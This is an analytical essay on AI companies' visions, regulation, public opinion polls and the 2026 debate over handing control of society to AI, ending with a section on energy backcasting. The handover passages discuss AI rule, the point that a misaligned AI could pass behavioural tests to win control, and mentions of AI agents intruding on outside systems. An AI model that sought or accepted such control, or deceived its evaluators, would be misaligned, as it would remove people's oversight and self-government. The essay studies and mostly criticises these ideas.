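Anthropic's spending fits its published position, but OpenAI's position is harder to reconcile with donations by its president, Brockman. In June, OpenAI proposed a federal law based partly on the RAISE Act, but Leading the Future, a committee funded by Brockman, had been campaigning against the act's author. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, had already complained to Goldman in April about attacks on politicians who promote policies that OpenAI now endorses, though he thought OpenAI's paper was a real improvement on its earlier ones. Leading the Future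 is separate from OpenAI. In November, Brockman joined Altman in proposing limits on superintelligence, so his views may have changed.

### Do the companies write their own rules?

Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, made a moderate version of this charge to Goldman. She said OpenAI's proposals would leave the company with a lot of freedom under constraints "it has largely helped define", and that this was a reason to bring in other voices rather than ignore the paper. James Andrew Lewis, a former American diplomat, told Earle more bluntly, "You get a benefit from regulation because it hinders your competitors."

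Anthropic's framework partly addresses Lewis's objection, because its thresholds exempt small companies. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53. According to CSIS, three known models were above the SB 53 threshold in May 2026, and around fifteen more were between the two. But Khan points out that compulsory audits and tests can act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up that grows large enough to need them. Khan was writing about OpenAI's blueprint, but the point applies to any rule with a size threshold. A company that already has a compliance department can bear the cost more easily.

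The companies may also influence how regulators measure danger. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would develop tests with the companies it was testing. Khan adds that good methods don't yet exist for some of the main risks, including loss of control. If Congress cancelled state laws before the Center had working tests, the old rules would end before the new ones could take effect.

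ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raises the separate concern that warnings about extinction distract from existing harms. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told ABC that armed forces already use AI systems to kill people. The article also connects the warnings to the companies' need for capital before they go public. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years.

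The best reply to all these critics is that some of the proposals would bind the companies that made them. Anthropic wants fines that grow with a company's worldwide revenue, and no immunity from lawsuits for companies that comply. It would also let states keep their own laws unless Congress passes something at least as strong. OpenAI's blueprint also has no general exemption from liability for severe harm, though Khan notes that it states this as a principle and leaves the legal standard to others.

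But a company gives up little by promising to accept a future law, so it helps to look at laws that have passed. Illinois kept the compulsory outside audits that California and New York dropped amid industry opposition. Anthropic supported the Illinois law, which applies to it and other large developers, though its support may not have been decisive.

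## Do the visions change what the public expects?

Legislators need votes, so a vision could also shape policy by changing what the public expects from AI. For that to happen, people would have to hear about the vision, believe it and want it. Someone who believes that AI will end most paid work may still hate the idea.

### Have people heard of the visions?

Few Americans can have read the essays. Even if all of the nearly 600,000 readers of *The Gentle Singularity* were American adults, they would make up less than 0.25% of the country's adult population. Others may encounter the ideas through the news, but pollsters have mostly asked about the authors rather than what they wrote.

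*Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 65% of Americans were unfamiliar with Altman in early October and 83% with Amodei, whose call for slower research had made headlines three weeks earlier. In April, a Verasight survey of 2,000 adults found that 31% were unfamiliar with Altman (*Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is*, 2026) and 50% with Amodei (*Half of Americans don't know who Dario Amodei is*, 2026). Part of the gap comes from the wording. Verasight let people say that their opinion was neither favourable nor unfavourable, and 24% chose that answer for each man. If those people are included, about 55% had no opinion of Altman and 74% had none of Amodei, which is much closer to Navigator's result.

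The vocabulary also spreads slowly. In Navigator's survey, 59% of people had heard little or nothing about President Trump's executive order renaming AI "Super Intelligence".

People can distrust an executive without knowing who he is. The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026) reports a CNBC survey in which more than three in four Americans aged 18 to 34 did not trust Amodei to act responsibly with AI. Unless young people know him far better than everyone else does, many of them were probably judging him only as the head of an AI company. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Amodei's explanation, quoted in Common Dreams (2026), is that Americans suspect technology companies of "cooking up some new way to screw them over". If the essays help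 give their authors authority, as Barkett argues, little of that authority extends to the general public.

### Which promises do people believe?

The best evidence comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which covers two surveys of American adults, with 1,330 respondents in February and March and 1,320 in June and July. The center asked what effect AI would have on thirteen areas of life over the next ten years. Several of these areas match promises in the essays.

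| Promise | Area in the survey | Expect a positive effect | Expect a negative effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei: decades of medical progress in a few years | Medical research and discoveries | 57% | 16% |
| Altman: virtual tutors for every child | Education and skills | 29% | 40% |
| Amodei: better public services | Effectiveness of government services | 24% | 31% |
| Altman: massive prosperity | The economy | 19% | 38% |
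| Amodei: cures for most mental illness | Mental health and well-being | 17% | 48% |
| Altman: a repaired climate | Environmental protection | 15% | 48% |
| Zuckerberg: more employment over time | Employment and jobs | 12% | 58% |

Medicine is the only one of the thirteen areas where more people expected AI to help than to harm. But expecting AI to help researchers is much more modest than expecting a century of progress in ten years. The negative answers don't always contradict the essays either. Someone who expects AI to harm the environment may be thinking of the electricity that data centres use, and someone worried about mental health may be thinking of current chatbots rather than future drugs.

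People are more pessimistic than optimistic about AI as a whole. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults by the Pew Research Center. Over the next 20 years, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society, 40% expected a negative one, and 31% expected equal amounts of both. People were less pessimistic about their own lives, with 23% expecting a positive effect and 31% a negative one.

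AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025) summarises an earlier Pew comparison in which 56% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The gap was wider for AI's effect on how people do their jobs, at 73% to 23%, according to The Next Web (2026). Experts know more about the technology, but many also make their living from it, and the survey can't separate the two influences. However, similar shares of both groups wanted more control and regulation, according to Benton Institute's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*.

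### Do people want the promised world?

*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the most direct test, a Blue Rose Research poll of slightly more than 2,000 American adults about futures that people at AI companies describe as success. A world without work appealed to 20%, while 65% opposed it. Of those polled, 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 72% opposed legal rights for AI.

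Teslo concludes that the public is rejecting "AI gone right", at least in its social and economic aspects. That conclusion seems fair for a world without work or human control, but not every company promises one. Zuckerberg predicts more employment, and Suleyman wants humans to stay in charge. An AI-run society is closer to *handover*, the deliberate transfer of control over society's direction from people to AI. Some people who build AI regard handover as a good outcome.

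The medical promises are much more popular. In Navigator's October survey, 67% of respondents found the prospect of medical advances from AI appealing. Many people seem to want these advances without the other changes AI companies envision.

Opposition to superintelligence itself is harder to measure. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of voters opposed companies building it. In the Blue Rose survey, only 45% wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist, but 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing.

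Answers to such questions depend heavily on the wording. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls, by the Economist, AP-NORC, Quinnipiac, CBS News and Fox News. The table adds the Pew and Blue Rose results.

| Pollster | When (2026) | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | 59%: use of AI is moving "too quickly" |
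| Pew | 17–23 February | 5,119 adults | 63%: AI is advancing "too quickly" |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | 43%: companies should slow down; 12%: stop |
| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | 47%: slow down "until their safety can be evaluated"; 30%: stop until then |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | 64%: AI is developing "too fast" |
| Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | 71%: AI is advancing "too quickly" |
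| Blue Rose | Reported in November | Just over 2,000 adults | 58%: would push a button to stop AI from advancing |

Support for stopping AI ranges from 12% to 58%. It was lowest when CBS offered a plain choice among stopping, slowing down, carrying on and speeding up. More people chose to stop when Quinnipiac described a pause that would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. Anyone who quotes one of these figures as the public's view of stopping AI should also quote the question.

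People who want AI to slow down can also still want the future that AI companies describe. Amodei, for example, wants companies to slow down and still hopes AI will help cure diseases.

### Can reading about the future change people's minds?

Unlike a survey, an experiment can show whether a text changed people's opinions. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou et al., 2026) asked Americans recruited online between January and May 2026 for their views on AI before and after they read one of five packets of articles. Four of the packets explained AI neutrally, two in language that made AI sound human and two without it. This difference in language had little effect on readers' views.

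The fifth packet, which 97 of the 815 participants read, warned of catastrophe. Its readers became less positive about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing. Hou and colleagues report the strength of this evidence as a Bayes factor, the ratio of how likely the data would be if views had changed to how likely they would be if views had not. For views of AI's effect on society, the ratio was about 147,000 to one, which makes it nearly certain that those views changed but doesn't measure how much.

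The warnings did not lead readers to expect AI to replace more workers, and the evidence on whether readers became more afraid of losing control of AI was inconclusive. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment cannot show whether the effect lasted even a day. The experiment had no optimistic packet and no question about support for regulation.

*The As-If Machine* (2026), by researchers at the University of Michigan, measured views on policy, but the topics were science funding (1,007 participants) and satellite security (894). Some participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under a particular policy. Others read an expert's story on the same topic or used the system to write about something unrelated. Compared with unrelated writing, the personal stories made the risks feel closer by 0.80 to 0.90 standard deviations (a measure of how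 much people's answers typically vary), which is a large effect. They shifted policy views by 0.67 standard deviations on satellites, but by only 0.10 on science funding, which could have been chance.

The expert's story is the nearest equivalent to a company's essay, and it apparently had much less effect. Subtracting the published effects suggests that it made the risks feel about half a standard deviation closer than unrelated writing did. But it did little to change what people wanted the government to do, moving views on satellites by only about 0.13 and views on science funding slightly in the wrong direction.

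The details of a scenario can also affect how much people support an AI project. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), AI researchers and members of the public imagined working for a company whose most advanced AI model had subjective experience. Their support for the project differed significantly across a version of the scenario with safeguards, a version without them and a control version.

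None of these experiments used an essay by Altman, Amodei or any other AI executive, so they don't directly show whether the companies' visions raise or lower support for AI. A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the biology section of *Machines of Loving Grace*, its section on work, or an unrelated article, then ask their views on AI and regulation that day and again a month later.

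### How a hopeful vision can backfire

A vision can lose support even among readers who believe it. An AI system that can outperform the best scientists can also do most people's jobs, so the more readers believe in the promised cures, the more they expect job losses too. The essays also call AI's arrival inevitable, which leaves readers who dislike this trade-off with no obvious way to refuse it.

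The Substack essay *Artificial Debates* explains how a populist politician could use this. Once people have heard that AI threatens their jobs and perhaps their lives, they will naturally ask why anyone is building it. The essay contends that the industry has no answer because the industry treats AI as inevitable. That is unfair to Amodei, who wrote *Machines of Loving Grace* largely to explain AI's possible benefits, but most voters don't know who he is. Even in the most AI-friendly group the essay describes, 42% are more excited and 46% are more concerned, so AI companies may have few enthusiastic defenders.

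This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is mixed. If hearing about AI's future made people afraid, those who had heard the most should be the most negative. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, adults under 30 fit this pattern. They had heard more about AI than older people, and 47% expected it to harm the country, while 11% expected it to help. Heavy users of AI had heard just as much, but 29% expected harm and 29% expected help. People who never used it had heard the least and were the most negative. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may use it more.

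Warnings don't always reduce support either. In September, AI leaders called for a slowdown, but by early October favourable views of AI had risen from 42% to 46% in Navigator's surveys, and unfavourable views had fallen from 51% to 45%.

### The 2026 midterm elections

Voters could act on these views in the November elections. Hendrix cites a Washington Post report that Democrats were attacking the Trump administration for resisting AI regulation. The Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins.

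On one reading, AI mattered a great deal in the 2026 midterms. *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, by the law firm WilmerHale (2026), describes candidates of both parties campaigning on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills they blamed on data centres. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, by the news site Transformer (2026), adds that the industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favouring safety did well.

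Transformer also offers the other reading, that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. This is probably closer to how people voted. In Navigator's October survey, 44% trusted neither party on AI or weren't sure, compared with 26% on jobs and the economy. An issue is unlikely to move many votes when so many people don't think either party would handle it better. It can still change what Congress does, because politicians respond to issues they think could lose them the next election.

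The anger was also mostly about local concerns. Between the two Annenberg surveys, opposition to new data centres in people's own areas rose from 49% to 61%. Over the same four months, the share who expected AI to harm the country barely changed, from 42% to 39%, so growing pessimism about AI's long-term future can't explain that rise.

### Products, news and films

People also form expectations about AI from things that have little to do with the essays. When Gottfried and colleagues asked people what type of AI first came to mind, 29% mentioned chatbots, the most common answer, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction, including films such as *The Terminator*. Only 1% mentioned technology companies, and another 1% mentioned medicine. The news has also given people many other grounds for their expectations, including incidents this year in which AI agents run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta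 intruded on outside computer systems.

The timing also suggests that the essays were not the main influence. In 2021, 37% of Americans told Pew that they were more concerned than excited about AI. By April 2025, Pew was reporting 51%, and news reports this August still gave the figure as "more than half". Most of the increase therefore came before *The Gentle Singularity* and everything Zuckerberg has written on superintelligence. ChatGPT, which came out in 2022, has probably done more to shape what Americans expect from AI than anything Altman has written. By February 2026, 44% of American adults were using it.

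## Who would hold power in these futures, and who objects?

Most Americans want people to go on making the major decisions, and the company leaders who write vision essays mostly claim to want the same. They are vaguer about which people should decide. Altman would leave most choices to users within bounds that society sets, Zuckerberg would leave them to each user, and Suleyman would leave them to humans in general. The leaders also write little about the possibility that once an AI gives better advice than any human adviser, the people in charge may routinely follow it and hold power in name only.

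In the autumn of 2026 this problem became the subject of a public quarrel, much of it about Amodei.

### Amodei on who decides

One passage in the section on work in *Machines of Loving Grace* worries Amodei's critics. Amodei considers what could replace the present economy once AI does almost everything more cheaply than people. He suggests that AI systems might run a capitalist economy of their own and give people resources according to "what the AI systems think makes sense to reward in humans". He adds that this judgment would ultimately be "derived from human values".

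Amodei's essay presents the idea that AI systems could set everyone's income as one guess among several, though it sounds like a plan when quoted alone. The other guesses include a universal basic income and the possibility that people stay economically valuable. Amodei writes that all of these ideas have many possible problems and would need a lot of experimentation. Still, this is a strange guess for someone who wants people in charge, because people would live on what the AI systems chose to give them. Amodei doesn't explain whose values would count or how anyone could appeal.

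*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026) collects several of his later remarks. In November 2024 he predicted that AI systems would lead scientific projects and be "ordering humans or other AI systems around". In a New York Times interview in February 2026 he said that people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. The same month he argued that democracies might eventually need fully autonomous weapons if their adversaries deployed them first. But he has also said that in many cases people will want to "stay in charge", even where an AI would decide better. This last remark matters most for the dispute, because in it he concedes that the best decision-maker isn't always the one who should decide.

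Amodei has also called repeatedly for democratic control. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a September CBS interview in which a reporter asked him whether he would hand the technology over to the government. He replied that a single government could abuse it as easily as a single company could. He preferred "some kind of joint governance" by several elected governments, which "would be the work of years". In February he had suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution, the document that guides how Anthropic's model behaves, but not yet, because legislatures are so slow.

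Lovely, a journalist who is writing a book against the race to build AGI, concludes that Amodei treats democratic involvement as a nice extra that can wait. That is harsh, given that Amodei has asked Congress for a power to block his own products. But the timetable is a problem, because Amodei estimates that powerful AI could arrive in 2027, and joint governance that takes years to build would then start after the most important decisions had been made.

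### The quarrel of autumn 2026

Scott Alexander, who writes the widely read blog Astral Codex Ten, published *Against Against Handover* in October. The essay distinguishes two views, as summarised in *AI*, a newsletter post about the dispute (Parekh, 2026). *Successionists* think AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth, even at humans' expense. *Handoverists* want people to keep putting their own interests first, but think that putting aligned AIs in control might serve those interests best. Alexander finds the handoverist view plausible, and reports that almost everyone in AI safety rejects the successionist one.

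He describes five versions of handover, including "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels" and "Night Watchman". In the fifth, "God", people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and then ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit".

Dean Ball, the head of OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, attacked the idea that AI will take over the running of companies and governments in a lecture at Harvard on 22 October. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports his claim that the industry has largely accepted this future. He said it is "consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree that it is good.

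Ball argued that believers in this consensus have overestimated how fast AI displaces people. If someone had described today's systems to them five or ten years ago, they would probably have predicted far more unemployment than there is. This is decent evidence about the speed of a handover to AI, but weaker evidence about whether one will happen, since it could happen slowly. Ball admitted that he could be wrong. He said liberalism may have to abandon many of its "foundational tenets" if companies run by AI begin to beat companies run by people. OpenAI published a written version on 18 November. In *The Silent Consensus*, Ball (2026) notes that the views are his own and not necessarily the company's.

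By then the argument had a larger audience. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), published a week before Ball's essay, describes conversations Teslo had in her first three weeks in San Francisco. Someone who builds AI at one of the big companies told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but he saw no other option after superintelligence. He thought it much better than what he feared most, "which is that we might all die".

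Parekh estimates that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies, and a higher share of people in core roles inside them, hold some version of the handover view. These figures are her impression from conversations, and nobody seems to have run a proper survey. Some of the people she met welcomed a benevolent AI ruler, while others were resigned to one as a way to avoid something worse, so counting the two groups together makes the idea look more popular than it is.

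Anthropic went public on 19 November, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief says claims that he wants humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026) pictures Amodei at the Nasdaq opening-bell ceremony that day. Three days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on X that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman had made a similar point earlier that month. He called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer if they would "lose all agency and control and voice" in return, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

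Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills did in her Axios report of 25 November. Drawing on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, she described a common view inside the company that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. She also cited an old company slide that emerged in litigation and contained the phrase "utopia ruled by god in a box". An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often publicly advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

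Amodei answered on X the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) quotes him calling it "absurd" to suggest he wants people to surrender their free will. He wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". A Chinese account of the post, 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026), adds that he thinks the argument against autocracy applies unchanged to government by AI.

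He distinguished government by AI from automating particular tasks, such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software. He thought society might want limits on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build their own successors without people. The Straits Times points out that he didn't say where the limit should be or address his earlier remarks.

The distinction between governing and doing tasks is useful, but many decisions involve both. Driving an ambulance is just a task, while deciding which patient gets the only available liver is also a small act of government. Amodei's phrase about life-critical cases covers both examples, and his denial leaves it unclear whether he would still hand over the liver decision.

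Two writers who follow the companies closely disagreed about whether Amodei's denial fit his record. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) found it consistent with everything Amodei had said in public. He traced the slide to a 2023 presentation and doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Williams (2026) replied that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Parekh gives one example, the co-founder Tom Brown, who said in a 2025 interview that he expected a "handoff". But Mowshowitz reports that Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, also disavowed the silent consensus.

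Mowshowitz seems right about Amodei's stated position, at least on who should govern. Williams has a better case about the company, where opinion is evidently divided. The chief executive's denial doesn't establish what his colleagues want, and they will help decide how much authority the next model gets.

### Should AI decide if it decides better?

Supporters of handing decisions over to AI often start with self-driving cars. They argue that once the cars demonstrably crash less often than human drivers, people should drive far less. Mills reports that Amodei and others extend this reasoning to medicine and disaster prevention. By this reasoning, if an AI can demonstrably save lives that a human decision-maker would lose, insisting on the human means more people die, and at some point that becomes hard to defend.

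Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, makes a moral version of this argument. Its essay argues that if people hand control to AI, they should choose systems that think carefully about ethics and act on their conclusions, even when these depart far from current practice. The group worries that obedient systems would make the moral beliefs of the twenty-first century permanent. Earlier generations were confident that slavery was acceptable, so it would be surprising if ours had made no serious moral mistakes.

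These arguments have some force, and democracies already accept a mild form of them. Legislatures let unelected central bankers set interest rates because the bankers usually do it better. But a legislature can take the power back by changing the law. It also chooses the goal, which in most countries includes low inflation, and anyone can check whether the bank has met it.

Cars are similar in that nearly everybody wants fewer crashes, insurers count them, and a city can order the cars off the road. Governing a society has no measure like the crash rate, because people disagree about what they want from it. An AI can be better at reaching a goal without having any special claim to choose one. This conflicts with Forethought's essay, in which the ideal system might reason its way to better goals than people have. People would then have to accept conclusions that look wrong to them, from a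 system whose reasoning they might not be able to follow.

Teslo's objections concern consent and proof. She finds it hard to see what democracy would mean after a handover, or when most of humanity would agree to one. People could in principle vote for a handover, but the polls suggest they would vote against it. Even a majority in favour would bind everyone born afterwards to a choice they might be unable to undo.

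She also asks how anyone could establish that the AI was benevolent, which Alexander's proposal depends on. Even if a benevolent AI would pass every behavioural test, an AI with other aims would have every reason to pass too if it knew that passing would bring it control. People couldn't tell the two apart by repeating the tests. Researchers would need to read a system's aims directly, and they can't yet do this well enough to risk a civilisation on the result.

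A handoverist can reply that nobody can verify a human ruler's benevolence either. That is why constitutions limit rulers instead of trusting them. Presidents face elections, eventually die, and need soldiers and officials to carry out their orders. An AI that ran the army and the civil service would face none of these limits, so Amodei's comparison with autocracy is a good one and, if anything, understates the danger.

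Reversible handovers avoid much of this. A parliament could let an AI set bus timetables or even tariffs for five years and then review the results. But if the human experts retire in the meantime and nobody learns to replace them, parliament could legally take the job back with no one able to do it.

Mowshowitz rejects handover, but he also offers an argument for it, that nobody has a better plan for a world with superintelligence. He thinks the alternatives are either worse or so unstable that they would collapse. Competition is one reason to take this argument seriously, since a company that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't. Mowshowitz describes a proposal by the computer scientist Boaz Barak, in which people stay in control by using AI to monitor other AI and keep aligned systems ahead of misaligned ones. Barak himself thinks the present path leads to a quick loss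 of control. Mowshowitz knows of only one plan that avoids handover without being equally doomed, which is not to build superintelligent AI.

The dispute therefore depends largely on whether superintelligence can be stopped or delayed. Teslo's acquaintance accepted rule by AI only after assuming that "we cannot stop at this point". Without that assumption, he would have had an outcome he preferred to rule by AI.

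### Rivals with something to sell

Wang's post appeared three days after Anthropic's shares started trading, and the Axios report appeared six days after trading started. On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the statement that proposed limits on superintelligence. Meta and OpenAI compete with Anthropic for customers, staff and investors, and they gain if the public comes to see Anthropic as the company that wants machines in charge. Mowshowitz suspects that the "top AI executives" in the Axios report were largely a cover for a message that OpenAI often promotes.

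But the positions are older than the share sale. Ball gave his lecture four weeks before it, and Altman made his remark about cancer near the start of November. Zuckerberg had been arguing against centralised superintelligence since July 2025. Wang was also responding to an Anthropic breakthrough on a famous mathematics problem. The timing is a reason to suspect the critics' motives and those of Amodei, who had new shareholders to reassure when he issued his denial, but it can't show what any of them believes.

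Amodei suggested a better test when he complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control while selling products that automate just as much as his. A company that put human agency first would presumably lose money by holding back some product that reduced it. Anthropic doesn't obviously pass this test either. According to its share filing, as reported by the Straits Times, Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September, and each new version "directly accelerates development of the next".

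Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the industry's leaders against a related charge, that their warnings of catastrophe are a trick to raise share prices or win favourable rules. He points out that many of them gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". This is good evidence that the fear is sincere. But the survey question groups permanent disempowerment with extinction, which is awkward for handoverists, some of whom are prepared to accept permanent disempowerment if the AI is kind.

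### Objectors outside the companies

The executives disagree about how much control people should keep once superintelligence exists. Lovely objects that they never asked anyone whether to build it. About 1,000 Americans did help Anthropic revise Claude's constitution, but the company remained free to ignore what they said. Lovely compares this consultation to market research. He asked Amodei whether any country's public, in a referendum or a citizens' assembly, would choose to allow recursive self-improvement. Torres (2026), in *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, likewise accuses the companies of deploying extremely dangerous technology without people's consent.

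Lovely's request for public consent is unusual, since no country held a vote before adopting electricity or the internet. His best justification comes from Amodei's own writing. If AI could replace human labour in general and might kill everyone, it is reasonable to want more consent than people gave to those technologies.

Groups outside the companies also have visions. In *The Stories We Govern By* (August 2025), Oldenburg and Papyshev compared three manifesto-style texts, one for each camp. They examined what future each text's writers want, what those writers think is wrong with society now, how they regard science and technology, and how much power they think people have over the risks of AI.

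The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, represents those who fear that AI will cause human extinction. It expects a superintelligence built with anything like current methods to kill everyone, so the question of who would rule alongside it hardly arises. MIRI's first concern is that humanity survives, which it believes requires governments to stop the race to build superintelligence. This view has found an audience. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) look back on the first year of the bestseller of the same name, which a congressman held up in the House in January.

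Among the accelerationists, Andreessen wants abundance through markets and faster technology. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out, represents critics who focus on AI's present harms. It denies that AI is inevitable and wants research that starts from the needs of particular communities, with the people affected helping to decide what to build and whether to build it.

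Andreessen would leave power with entrepreneurs and their customers, while MIRI would need governments strong enough to enforce a worldwide ban. DAIR would spread power among communities, which suits a speech-recognition tool for a language with few speakers better than a model that costs billions of dollars to train. One text is a small sample of a whole camp's views, and someone like Amodei, who fears extinction from AI but is building it anyway, doesn't fit well in any of the three camps. Oldenburg and Papyshev end by recommending practical regulation that doesn't depend on any one of these predictions coming true.

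James O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (Noema, December 2025) argues that people who call superintelligence inevitable are making a political claim and presenting it as a prediction. He wants the public to debate it like any other political claim. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) adds that treating superintelligence as inevitable makes democratic governance a lower priority, and connects this to how funding is allocated. The funder Open Philanthropy, for example, has directed $336 million to safety research focused on alignment.

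Both are right that the claim of inevitability is convenient for the companies, but it could still be true. Critics who want to refute it need to show how one or more governments could stop or slow the race. MIRI at least tries to do this, though it shares the belief in superintelligence that O'Sullivan distrusts.

Religious objections are based on human dignity, so they would apply even to an AI that governed well. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate in 2028, told Axios that God gave dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents". Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), to protecting the human person in the age of AI. On 30 October he told a group of AI scientists that decisions about life, freedom and the use of force must stay under human oversight, according to Catholic World News's *Pope offers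 scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (2026). He also warned that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure the responsibility of the people behind them. He thinks many of the right ethical principles are already known, and that the world now needs institutions, especially international ones, to apply them.

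## How does backcasting turn a wanted future into milestones?

The dispute over handover is mostly about which future to want. Backcasting starts from a future somebody has already chosen and works backward to something people could start on now. Energy planners developed the method, and one of their plans is detailed enough to show how it works and where it goes wrong.

### A reply to the energy forecasts of the 1970s

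In the 1970s, energy planners usually projected demand by extending past trends. They expected it to rise rapidly and concluded that their countries needed many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear plants. The energy analyst Amory Lovins objected that future demand depends mainly on policy decisions. He proposed describing one or more desirable futures and then working out which policies could lead there, a method he called "backwards-looking analysis". *Backcasting for a sustainable future* (Quist, 2007) traces backcasting to this proposal.

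John Robinson, a Canadian researcher, gave the method its present name in *Energy backcasting* (1982). He turned Lovins's idea into six steps. The central step was to model the economy of the chosen future year and calculate how much energy it would need. Robinson wanted policymakers to use the results not as a blueprint but to compare several futures by their feasibility and their effects on society and the environment.

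In *Futures under glass*, Robinson (1990) applied backcasting to environmental and development problems 20 to 100 years ahead. He also pointed out that planners can start from a future they fear and work out how to avoid it.

In 1996, the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg described when backcasting suits a problem better than forecasting. By Quist's summary, the problem should be complex, persistent and solvable only through major change. Present trends should be part of the problem, since a forecast built on them is unlikely to show how to break them. The other conditions are that markets are failing to deal with some of the harm and that there is enough time to develop radically different alternatives.

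Climate change meets all five conditions. The companies' visions of AI fit the last one less well. Amodei's compressed century would take five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, much less than the 20 to 100 years Robinson had in mind.

Forecasts still have a use in backcasting. Two other Swedish researchers, Höjer and Mattsson, suggested first comparing the best available forecast with the wanted future. A backcast is unnecessary if present trends already lead to that future.

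Wilson, Tansey and Leroy describe in *Integrated Backcasting* how the early studies took a desirable future from experts and analysed whether it was feasible. In the early 1990s, Dutch researchers began to involve companies, public-interest groups and others with a stake in the result. A later European project on sustainable households planned to do all its backcasting in one workshop, but it took up a large part of the project. In western Canada, Robinson used a computer model that let residents of a river basin choose some policies, see the resulting future, and try again if they disliked it.

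### Working backwards from 2050

In May 2021, the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, published a roadmap to net-zero emissions by 2050. At net zero, the energy sector would add no more carbon dioxide to the atmosphere than it removed. The agency's annual World Energy Outlook has included an updated version of this pathway alongside scenarios that start from present policies and work forwards. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* (2025) labels the net-zero pathway "normative" and stresses that none of the agency's scenarios is a forecast.

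Backcasting starts by describing the end state. The IEA's *Pathway to critical and formidable goal of net-zero emissions by 2050*, which announced the roadmap, does this in unusual detail. In 2050, the world economy is more than twice as big as in 2021 and serves two billion more people, but uses about 8% less energy. Nearly 90% of electricity comes from renewable sources. Fossil fuels supply slightly over a fifth of all energy, down from almost four-fifths. The world has an even chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C.

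Next, the planner lists the conditions this world depends on. Power stations must stop adding carbon dioxide to the atmosphere, and cars must run on something other than petrol. Some of the technology must also be developed, because almost half of the emissions cuts in 2050 would come from technologies that were only prototypes or demonstrations in 2021. Governments therefore had to pay for research long before anyone could install these technologies.

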